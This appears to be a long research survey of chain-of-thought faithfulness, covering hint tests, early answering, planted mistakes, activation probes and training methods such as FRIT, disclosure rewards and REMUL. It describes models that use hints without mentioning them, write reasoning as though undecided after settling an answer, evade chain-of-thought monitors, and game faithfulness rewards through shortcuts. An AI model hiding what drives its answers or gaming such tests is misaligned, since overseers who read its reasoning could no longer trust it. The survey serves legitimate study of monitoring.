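If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its trace is incomplete, but the model didn't necessarily invent the reasoning after choosing its answer. For example, a shopping agent might read a laptop's reviews first because the laptop has a "bestseller" badge, find that they are good, write about them, and buy the laptop. If bad reviews would have stopped the purchase, the written argument affected the decision, even though it omits the badge.

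Zaman and Srivastava looked for this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that doesn't. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted prompt and the trace the model writes in response to it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c) - p(x,c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h) - p(x,c)\big]$$

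In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 10% under the original prompt and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Keeping the original prompt but using the trace written with the hint present raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions, even though none of these traces mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when a metadata tag stated the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. A hint that the trace doesn't mention can therefore affect the answer mainly directly or mainly through the trace.

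They also argue that many traces omit the hint for lack of room, because repeated sampling makes a mention more likely. Given sixteen attempts, a Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while the two Llama models stayed below half. This argument is weaker, because a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of independent attempts would also reach about 89% over sixteen, and anyone monitoring an agent normally gets one trace. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts barely helped.

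### Cutting the trace short

Early answering tests whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this by cutting off a model's finished traces after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all six, the last five sentences didn't change it.

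The area-over-the-curve score (AOC) turns this into one number. Let $m(f)$ be the share of cases in which the model, given the first fraction $f$ of its trace, already gives the answer it would give after the whole trace. The score is

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

A score near 0 means that the trace rarely changes the answer. When the trace is cut at even intervals, a simple estimate of the score is 1 minus the average match rate. Suppose a model already gives its final answer in 90, 92, 95 and 98% of cases after 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the trace. The average is 93.75%, so the score is about 0.06. If the rates are 30, 45, 70 and 90%, the average is 58.75% and the score is about 0.41. Drawing straight lines between the points, with a 100% match at the end, would give about 0.05 and 0.33, so scores are comparable only between studies that calculate them the same way. Papers such as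 *CASE* (2026) still use the score.

Lanham and colleagues applied it to a 175-billion-parameter assistant whose traces averaged four sentences. They also calculated the score for injected mistakes, where it measures how far an error in the trace changes the answer. Some of the results were:

| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, injected mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
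|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the reasoning trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so the score measures whether a model relies on its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is good. Models also relied on their reasoning less as they became better at a task. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. These models are several generations old, but the pattern makes sense because a model that can answer immediately has little need for a trace.

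Early answering penalises redundant checks. An agent might find the cheapest laptop, open the manufacturer's page to confirm the memory, and buy it. The check would have changed the agent's choice if the page had listed 8 GB, but it confirmed the memory, so the test counts it as unused.

The opposite error arises when a model depends on having a trace but not on what the trace contains. The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with dots, and *CASE* counts a changed answer as a sign of reliance on the reasoning. But the answer may also change because a row of dots is a strange input. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly on two question sets as the dots grew longer. A similar problem may have affected *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, where one measure blocks the model's access to its trace and records how far the answer probabilities shift. By that measure, Qwen3-8B relied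 on its trace less than the DeepSeek model, although it acknowledged hints far more often. A gradient-based measure, which tracks how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part of the input, ranked the two models as expected.

A variant cuts the written reasoning short and lets the model continue from there. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restarted models from many points in their traces on competition mathematics, typically 128 times per point, and counted how often they reached the right answer. Success rates often jumped at one key step, such as noticing a symmetry, and sometimes fell when the model pursued a dead end. In 20% of the successful traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate stayed near zero until the end, which usually meant the model had guessed. This method can miss necessary steps, because a long multiplication the model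 always gets right won't raise the success rate, even if the model has to write it out.

### Planting a mistake

In Lanham and colleagues' version of mistake injection, a second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The planted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, whereas a model that ignored its trace would have answered 7.2%.

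Planting errors in a trace is an imperfect test because models can detect them. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, altered single digits in 256 traces in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B added two three-digit numbers. On average, the next number the model wrote was consistent with the altered one only 39.3% of the time. At the final step, where the model only has to copy the sum from its trace into its answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise.

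They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73%, the model openly corrected the error, and in 3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 13%, it kept reasoning with the error but gave the right sum without explaining the change. In 10%, it added an unnecessary step that made the error look intended. Under a test that checks only the final answer, almost all of these would count as evidence that the model ignores its trace. But a model that corrects a wrong digit has evidently read the trace, even if, as Kang and colleagues warn, some corrections are rationalisations of a sum it already had.

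A further experiment suggests that the edit itself changes how the model works. A language model's attention determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. For one addition step, Kang and colleagues forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited traces. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% without this constraint. Mistake injection therefore probably understates how much a model relies on unedited steps. However, forcing the attention patterns is also artificial, so the 73.3% figure doesn't measure ordinary reliance.

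### Reading the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from the activations over part of its reasoning trace. At each point, they compared the probe with the model's own answer when forced to give one early, and with a reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the final answer long before the reader finds one in the text, the model is writing as though it were undecided when its answer is largely settled.

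On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, this happened often. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe gave one answer more than 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The paper summarizes this with the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where zero means they improve at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a substantial difference remained on the harder questions.

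Some of the apparent hesitation reflected real uncertainty. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were about half as frequent per step when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when these moments occurred and when the probe's prediction shifted.

Later reasoning can also change the answer after a probe becomes confident. In another of their examples, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that is correct in Python 2. The difference between the two versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping the model when the probe became confident would have given the wrong answer. Such cases were uncommon across all the questions, since stopping at 95% confidence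 on MMLU-Redux kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the text.

### How unfaithful are traces?

Sceptics take these results to show that the written reasoning is mostly rationalisation. Barez and colleagues, in *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. This trust often seems misplaced, since models can use hints without mentioning them and a probe can read answers from the start of the reasoning.

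The other reading is that traces are informative when the task is too hard to do without them. The usual reference for this view is *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues, which Kang and colleagues cite for the finding that traces probably matter more to the answer on harder tasks. The algebra scores and R1's results on GPQA-Diamond also fit this view, as does an experiment in which Bachmann and colleagues gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20% of the trace could let the weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, so the text must have contained progress toward a solution, whether or not the stronger model used it.

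The two readings rest on different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hint tests deliberately give the model a shortcut, so they measure what it does when one is available, but they can't measure how often it finds one in ordinary use. Lanham and colleagues also concede that they can't check any of their tests against the model's real reasoning, because they have no independent way to observe it.

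Task difficulty explains much of the variation in how much written reasoning drives the answer, but a hard agent task still contains many easy steps, which may not depend on the trace. An agent could need its trace to remember which of forty shops it has visited, yet choose the forty-first for a reason it never writes down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor can miss what it needs to catch even when the model needs its written reasoning.

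### From test results to training labels

These tests have faults, but they supply information that reading a trace can't, and preference training doesn't need perfect labels. Suppose a test passes 70% of faithful traces and 20% of unfaithful ones. A developer runs it on pairs that contain one of each and labels a pair only when exactly one trace passes, preferring that trace. Only the faithful trace passes in $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of pairs, and only the unfaithful one passes in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$. The other 38% get no label. About 90% of the labels are therefore right, which is far better than the GPT-4o judge that preferred the unfaithful response in most comparisons.

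That calculation assumes that the errors are random. Training can average out random errors, but the agent will learn systematic ones. If early answering always gives redundant checks a low score, an agent trained on its labels will stop double-checking the memory before it buys a laptop. If the label rewards any mention of a planted hint, the agent may learn to mention hints whether or not they influenced its answer, a risk that Zaman and Srivastava raise. Combining tests with different weaknesses should help, but it would require more runs.

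## Training on labels made by faithfulness tests

Developers can use a faithfulness test to choose the preferred response in each preference pair, or use its result directly as a reward. Researchers have tried both, but so far only with models of at most 8 billion parameters and on short questions rather than agent tasks. Preference pairs have produced small gains, while direct rewards have produced much larger ones, mainly for the kind of influence used in training.

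### One arithmetic problem, two traces

*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on mistake injection. The method, Faithful Reasoning via Intervention Training, replaces one step of a model's trace with an unrelated fact and lets the model continue from there. If the final answer changes, the step counts as causally important.

The replacements come from a store of 250,000 Wikidata facts and 100,000 simple sums. A program finds the group of facts closest in meaning to the step and picks one of moderate similarity. A language model then rewrites that fact in the style of the step. The model is also told to make the new sentence fit the context and contradict the original, so in practice the replacement can be a competing claim instead of an irrelevant one.

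One of the examples in Swaroop and colleagues' prompt asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 3 and Bob gives her 2 more. The trace has three steps:

1. Alice starts with 3 apples.
2. Bob gives Alice 2 additional apples.
3. Adding 3 and 2 gives 5.

FRIT might process it as follows, with invented replies from the model. The program replaces step 1 with "Alice starts with 9 − 2 = 7 apples". The model continues from 7 and its answer changes to 9, so the original step 1 stays. Next, the program replaces step 2 with "Bob gives Alice 8 − 4 = 4 apples". The model takes the number 2 from the question instead and still answers 5, so step 2 fails the test. The program deletes steps 2 and 3 and has the model write new ones until it arrives at 5 again. The model writes a single step, "Adding Bob's 2 apples gives 5". Replacing that step with "Adding Bob's 6 apples gives 9" changes the answer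 to 9, so the new step stays and the trace is complete.

The preferred trace is therefore "Alice starts with 3 apples. Adding Bob's 2 apples gives 5." The program makes the rejected trace by replacing a randomly chosen step of the original three, which might give "Alice starts with 3 apples. Six times seven is 42. Adding 3 and 2 gives 5." Both traces end with the model's original answer, whether or not it is right, so the pair doesn't directly teach the model which answer is correct.

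In this example, the test removed the sentence about Bob's gift even though the problem can't be solved without the number in it. The model didn't need this copy of the number because it could read the original in the question. Much of an agent's trace consists of such copies, because the agent writes notes about pages that are still in its input.

In each of three training rounds, Swaroop and colleagues drew 480 prompts from five sets of mathematics and commonsense questions, built new pairs and ran DPO on them once. The procedure took about 24 hours on four GPUs for Qwen3-8B. Repeating the DPO part with the published pairs takes only 10 to 15 minutes on two GPUs, so the tests account for nearly all of the computation.

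### What FRIT changed

The main result is the share of steps that are causally important. The numbers in brackets are standard errors over four runs, and the error of each change is calculated assuming that the before and after figures are independent.

| Model and questions | Before | After FRIT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.2% (0.8) | 66.6% (0.3) | +3.4 (0.9) |
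| Mistral-7B, SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 43.9% (1.0) | 45.4% (1.2) | +1.5 (1.6) |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 83.9% (0.7) | 84.7% (0.9) | +0.8 (1.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9% (2.6) | 33.6% (5.0) | +0.7 (5.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9% (3.1) | 27.3% (3.2) | +0.5 (4.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6% (4.6) | 41.1% (2.4) | +1.5 (5.2) |

Only Mistral on GSM8K shows a clear effect. For Qwen on the same questions, the data are compatible with a rise or a fall of about ten points. Swaroop and colleagues also used an older version of the test, which replaces a step but leaves the later steps unchanged, and all six scores rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The small rises in all twelve scores suggest that FRIT has some effect, although the scores come from only two models and aren't independent.

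Gains of this size are common in this area. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested choosing different worked examples for the prompt, which takes less compute than training. This never changed Llama-3-8B's faithfulness score by more than 4 points, with errors of 2 or 3.

FRIT also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 35.0% to 42.6% for Mistral and from 91.4% to 96.0% for Qwen. Swaroop and colleagues call this an emergent property of greater faithfulness. Qwen's results count against that explanation because its accuracy rose without any clear change in the share of important steps. A simpler explanation is that DPO teaches the model to stay on topic, since every rejected trace contains a sentence that doesn't belong. Staying on topic could help with arithmetic whether or not the model relies on what it writes.

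Oddly, the score is also higher for the model that doesn't benefit from writing a trace. Mistral answers 37.0% of the GSM8K questions correctly without a trace and 35.0% with one, yet nearly two thirds of its steps count as important. Only a third of Qwen's steps do, although writing a trace raises its accuracy from 50.0% to 91.4%.

Part of the reason is probably that a stronger model detects the foreign sentence and recovers, as GPT-OSS-20B often did when Kang and colleagues altered its digits. A weaker model may also change its answer by chance, since the models' output was partly random. The test has no control run in which the model continues from the unaltered step, so if a model often gives a different answer on a second try, many of its steps will look important.

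DPO receives only the two texts and a label, not the test itself, so it can teach the model to write the kind of trace that passed without making the answer depend on that trace. In each rejected text, the model ignores an inserted sentence and gives its original answer, and DPO makes that whole sequence less likely. The model may learn from this to follow whatever is in its trace, which would raise its test score but also make it worse at recovering from a mistake in the trace.

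### Labels that expire

Whether a trace is faithful depends on the model that wrote it, so faithfulness labels go out of date as training changes the model's weights. Swaroop and colleagues call this "faithfulness drift". It doesn't affect a judgment that one reply is more polite than another, which stays true however much the model changes.

In the apple problem, the trace was labeled faithful because the model answered 9 when the trace gave Alice seven apples. After a round of training, the model might compute the sum directly from the question instead. The same trace would then be unfaithful, but DPO would still reinforce it.

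Building new pairs at the start of each round limits the problem, but the labels still become outdated within a round. Swaroop and colleagues didn't measure how quickly this happens, though they suggest comparing different renewal intervals. Renewing the pairs more often requires more tests, and on a long agent task each test could mean rerunning a large part of the trajectory.

GRPO seems better suited to this, since it samples new outputs from the current model throughout training, but the reward would have to include a new test for each output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, ruled out GRPO because almost all of their tests took too long. GRPO becomes practical if the test is simple and the developer runs the slow part only once, but then the labels are never updated.

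### Rewarding a model for naming its influences

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with a version of the planted-hint test. They insert something into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ be 1 if the model's explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

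$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model therefore gets no reward if it omits an insertion that changed its answer or mentions one that didn't. This addresses the worry that an agent would learn to mention every hint. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentions it, or never does, is right only half the time.

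The model gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't have driven the answer and isn't a trace in the sense used so far. The reward trains the model to report its influences correctly, but not to reason in writing and then rely on the result.

The score for a whole dataset is the correlation between $I$ and $M$. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced this measure, called phi-CCT, with a proof that a model can't expect a score above zero unless it has some information about which words matter. Suppose an insertion changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases. The explanation mentions it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The score is then

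$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6$$

A score of 0.6 corresponds to about 80% accuracy on balanced data if both kinds of error are equally common.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 6,000 examples. They trained some models on questions with a single inserted word, such as "secretly", and others on questions with an inserted opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The "new sets" in the table below contain questions the models didn't see in training, with the same kind of insertion.

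| Insertion and model | Before | After | New sets, before | New sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Words, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

These changes are much larger than FRIT's. The skill carried over to new questions for opinions, especially in Qwen, but hardly at all for single words. An opinion is easy to recognise because it is always the same type of sentence at the end of the question, whereas an inserted word can be anywhere.

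Training on one kind of insertion transferred weakly to the other. In the results table, the Llama model trained on opinions scored 0.18 on single words, up from 0.05, and the one trained on single words scored 0.06 on opinions, up from 0.04. The paper's text instead reports the 0.18 for transfer from words to opinions, and treats it as a sign that training on arbitrary words teaches a more general rule. If the table is right, the results don't support that explanation.

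Another weakness is how the program detects a mention. For single words, it searches the explanation for a form of the inserted word. In one example, Cheah and colleagues added the word "tutorially" to an answer option about giving directions "in an organized fashion", and Llama switched to a different option. Before training, its explanation didn't include the word. After training, it wrote that the character would not worry about being organised "in a tutorially fashion", and it received the full reward, even though a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the word had changed the answer.

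A separate experiment suggests that disclosure needs its own training. Cheah and colleagues used supervised training to teach the models to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, Qwen's correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But the trained models still didn't mention the influences when explaining their answers. So a model may be able to identify what influenced it when asked and still leave it out of its explanation.

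The labels came from the starting model and stayed fixed during training, so the method is subject to faithfulness drift and lacks even FRIT's partial remedy. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving toward the old labels rather than from better disclosure. They didn't measure whether training changed the models' accuracy. They checked whether the models had learned to copy large parts of the question to be sure of including the right word, and found no sign of it. The explanations became shorter, particularly when the model mentioned no influence.

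### Does training on one test improve the others?

FRIT and the disclosure reward each train on one kind of test. The choice of test would matter little if all tests measured the same property. Sun and colleagues examined whether they do by training on one test and measuring the effect on others. For each question, they sampled several traces from a model, scored them with the chosen test and made a preference pair from the best and the worst. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

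Four of the tests alter the trace by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing its first part. A fifth compares the words of the question that matter for the answer with those that matter for the trace. The sixth alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step, then checks whether its answer changes. Sun and colleagues call what this test measures parametric faithfulness.

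Training on a test that alters the trace improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, training method, test and question set. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the trace-altering tests in 47 of 55 combinations. Although the two approaches succeeded about equally often, Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable target because the gains from training on the trace-altering tests varied a lot in size.

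Gains transferred less well among the four tests that alter the trace. Training on one of them improved another in 96 of 144 cases, when chance alone would give about 72. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because the mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer after an edit, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping its answer after a rewording. A model that reacts to every edit will therefore do well on the mistake test and badly on the paraphrasing test. FRIT's pairs reward only sensitivity to edits, so developers who use them should probably also run a paraphrasing test.

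Combining models improved scores on some tests but not others. Sun and colleagues separately trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one on traces cut short and the other on filler, then added their weight changes together. On the science questions, training only on traces cut short raised the score for that test from 0.12 to 0.15, while the combined model reached 0.38. The paraphrasing score, for which zero is best, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

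Without merging, most of the gains were much smaller. DPO raised scores by an average of 0.020 across all the tests, compared with 0.013 for supervised training on the best traces alone, so including the rejected trace in each pair seems to help. With DPO, accuracy rose by 6.3 points on the science questions but barely changed on the logic questions.

It also isn't obvious that the models began to rely more on their traces. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a good strategy for improving health, and it chose a spa trip both before and after training. Before training, it wrote in its trace that a spa trip might not improve health much. After training, it wrote that rest promotes health. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains on tests that alter the trace to this kind of closer agreement between reasoning and answer. A judge who only reads the text could have asked for the same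 improvement.

The unlearning test makes the model less likely to produce an important word from the step being tested. In mathematics and code, the important parts are often numbers and operators, and suppressing those would disrupt many unrelated calculations. Most software agents would run into this problem.

### GRPO against DPO

A direct comparison of the two training methods would help developers choose between them. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with each method and tested them on 200 questions from GSM8K. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO had the better scores for what they call faithfulness:

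| 14-billion-parameter model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Trace entails the reference solution | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| Model judge's rating | 0.576 | 0.748 |

But the last two measures don't test the model's own reasoning. One uses a language model to check whether the trace logically implies a reference solution, and the other uses a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, to rate the trace for coherence and correctness. The entailment score is also hard to interpret, because the smallest model trained with GRPO answered only 25% of the questions correctly but scored 0.476, almost as high as the largest model.

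GRPO's rewards covered format, correct answers and consistent numbers, while the DPO models learned from about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs, so the two groups differed in what they learned from as well as in the algorithm. Mohammadi and colleagues report no scores for untrained models, so it is unclear whether either method improved the traces. Both methods did very badly at 3 billion parameters, where GRPO got 5.5% of the answers right, probably because the same training settings don't suit every size. The study is reasonable evidence that GRPO with these rewards produced better-looking solutions in the larger models, but whether GRPO or DPO makes traces more faithful remains open.

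### Rewards for steps that the evidence supports

Two methods from 2026, both called FaithRL, mainly reward steps that the given documents support, which is a different property from faithfulness. Such a reward would favour the earlier shopping agent whose accurate comparison had no effect on its purchase, because every price it compared is on a page. The agent that misread the memory at shop C would score badly, even though its trace was faithful.

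*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions that require facts from several documents. In a successful attempt, supported steps receive full credit and unsupported ones receive less. In a failed attempt, unsupported steps receive most of the penalty, so the model doesn't unlearn the supported ones. Compared with other reinforcement learning methods, this reduced made-up answers by 4.7 points on average and increased correct ones by 1.6.

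The other FaithRL is the sentence-scoring method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. It also cuts the trace off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there, so that training can compare the two. On average, its accuracy was 7.29% higher than the best competing method's, and its answers were supported 1.73% more often. Results from the smallest DeepSeek model in the study show why such a method is needed. On questions about news articles, the text supported 67.4% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

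An agent that invents fewer facts is more useful, and its mistakes are easier to trace. These methods give no direct evidence about whether the agent acts on the facts it writes down.

### When a consistency reward led to shortcuts

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, such as how many objects there are or which way something faces. They call a response faithful if a judge model finds that its final answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning trace. This is weaker than the usual sense of faithfulness, because a model can choose an answer first and then write an argument for it, but a mismatch is still a bad sign.

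During GRPO training with a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose while the share of consistent responses generally fell. Zhao and colleagues also call this decline "faithfulness drift", though it is unrelated to expired labels.

They then tried to make the model harder to mislead. In 40% of the training prompts, they added either a caption for the image or the opening lines of a trace. Half of these additions pointed to a wrong answer, so that the model would not learn to always trust or always distrust them. After this training, wrong captions misled the model much less often, but its consistency still declined.

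The next step was to give credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. This reward helped keep traces and answers consistent. But when Zhao and colleagues combined it with the added captions and openings, training collapsed onto a shortcut. The model learned to go along with the helpful additions, which brought the maximum reward, without learning to tell good additions from bad ones.

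The combined reward probably makes the misleading prompts much harder to learn from. Suppose the prompt forces a trace to begin with the claim that a car faces left, when it faces right. Under the plain outcome reward, the model can ignore that opening, answer "right" and get full credit. To get full credit under the combined reward, it must also retract the claim in the trace and argue for the correct answer. If the opening is true, the model only has to continue from it to be both correct and consistent.

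Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs a starting model that can already distinguish valid signals from invalid ones. They also found that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data, which is a reason for caution about small gains from a single training run.

The same thing could happen to a shopping agent. Suppose many of the pages it reads begin with a line recommending a "best value" laptop, and the line is usually right. If the agent is rewarded only when it buys the right laptop and its trace argues for that purchase, the easiest way to earn the reward is to repeat the recommendation and buy the laptop. The agent would then stop comparing prices, though its trace would be faithful in a sense, since it would be following the recommendation it wrote down.

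## Rewarding reasoning that another reader can use

Faithfulness tests take a lot of compute because they rerun the model during training. Another approach gives the model's reasoning to a second model and rewards the first if the second can use it, for instance to reach the same answer. Vague reasoning is harder to get rewarded this way than with a judge that only rates it, because the second model has to work from it.

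Researchers first used the idea to make solutions more legible, meaning easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used what they called a prover-verifier game to train a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could verify. The strong model, the prover, sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes had to get wrong solutions past it, which trained the verifier to catch errors. A solution could be just as easy to check if the prover had found the answer by a different method from the one it wrote down.

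### Letting other models finish the reasoning

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, make a bolder claim, that traces which other models can follow will also be more faithful. In their method, Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners (REMUL), a speaker model answers a question and writes a trace. A program cuts the trace after 25, 50 and 75% of its lines. Three listener models (Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral 3, each with about 14 billion parameters) receive the question and the shortened trace, continue the reasoning and give their own answers. Their input doesn't include the speaker's answer $a$. If listener $i$ answers $a_j^i$ after cut $j$, the speaker's reward is

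$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\big[a_j^i = a\big]$$

Suppose the speaker picks shop C. One listener also picks C after reading a quarter of the trace, two do after half, and all three do after three quarters. The matches add up to a reward of six out of a possible nine, and the speaker trains on this reward with GRPO.

The matching reward is the same whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A wrong answer earns nine points if all the listeners also reach it, while a correct answer that depends on an insight late in the trace may earn very few. Sivakumaran and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds three points to the reward for a correct answer. The other, which became REMUL, trains on the matching reward alone and then fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on correct answers. The loss in this second step covers only the words of the final answer, so it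 doesn't directly train the wording of the trace.

They trained on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and tested on four other sets of logic and deduction questions. The table gives the average change over those four sets, in percentage points. Hint acknowledgement is the share of responses that mention the hint, among those where the hint changed the answer.

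| Training | Qwen3, accuracy | Qwen3, hint acknowledgement | Phi-4, accuracy | Phi-4, hint acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |

The matching reward improved acknowledgement but reduced accuracy, and training on correct answers did the reverse. Combining the two in one reward made the models worse on both measures. REMUL's two separate steps improved both measures, though by less than the best single-purpose training did.

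Directly rewarding acknowledgement increased it by far the most, but also reduced accuracy the most. It also lowered Qwen3's area-over-the-curve scores, for both shortened traces and injected mistakes, on all four question sets. REMUL raised those scores by about 0.03 on average. The best evidence for REMUL is that it improved several measures it never trained on.

The gains in acknowledgement are small, however. On the hardest set of questions, Qwen3 acknowledged the hint in 34 of 60 cases before training and 35 of 59 afterwards. On the largest set, the share rose from 67.3% of 1,247 cases to 70.1% of 1,261, a difference of about one and a half standard errors if the two samples are independent. But the share rose in all eight combinations of model and question set, so the effect is probably real.

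The nature of the effect is less clear, because the program counts an acknowledgement whenever it finds a phrase such as "You said", "I agree" or "Hint". A model that had only become more deferential would also write these phrases more often. Qwen3 did switch to the hinted answer more often after REMUL, in 41.8% of cases, up from 38.6%. The hint in the published prompt always gives the correct answer, so the experiment also doesn't cover cases where the user guesses wrong.

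If a trace argues for shop A but the correct answer is shop C, the fine-tuning step teaches the model to depart from its trace, because it trains on the answer alone. This may be one reason REMUL's gain in acknowledgement is smaller than the gain from the matching reward alone.

### Hiding the question

REMUL's listeners have the question, so they can solve it themselves and ignore the trace. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads the question and writes a trace of limited length, then has to predict the answer from the trace alone, without seeing the question again. The name comes from Markov processes in probability theory, where the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

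The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}')$$

Here $\pi'$ is the frozen copy, $\text{trace}'$ is the trace it wrote, and the answer is the correct one. If the correct answer has a probability of 60% after the new trace and 20% after the old one, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

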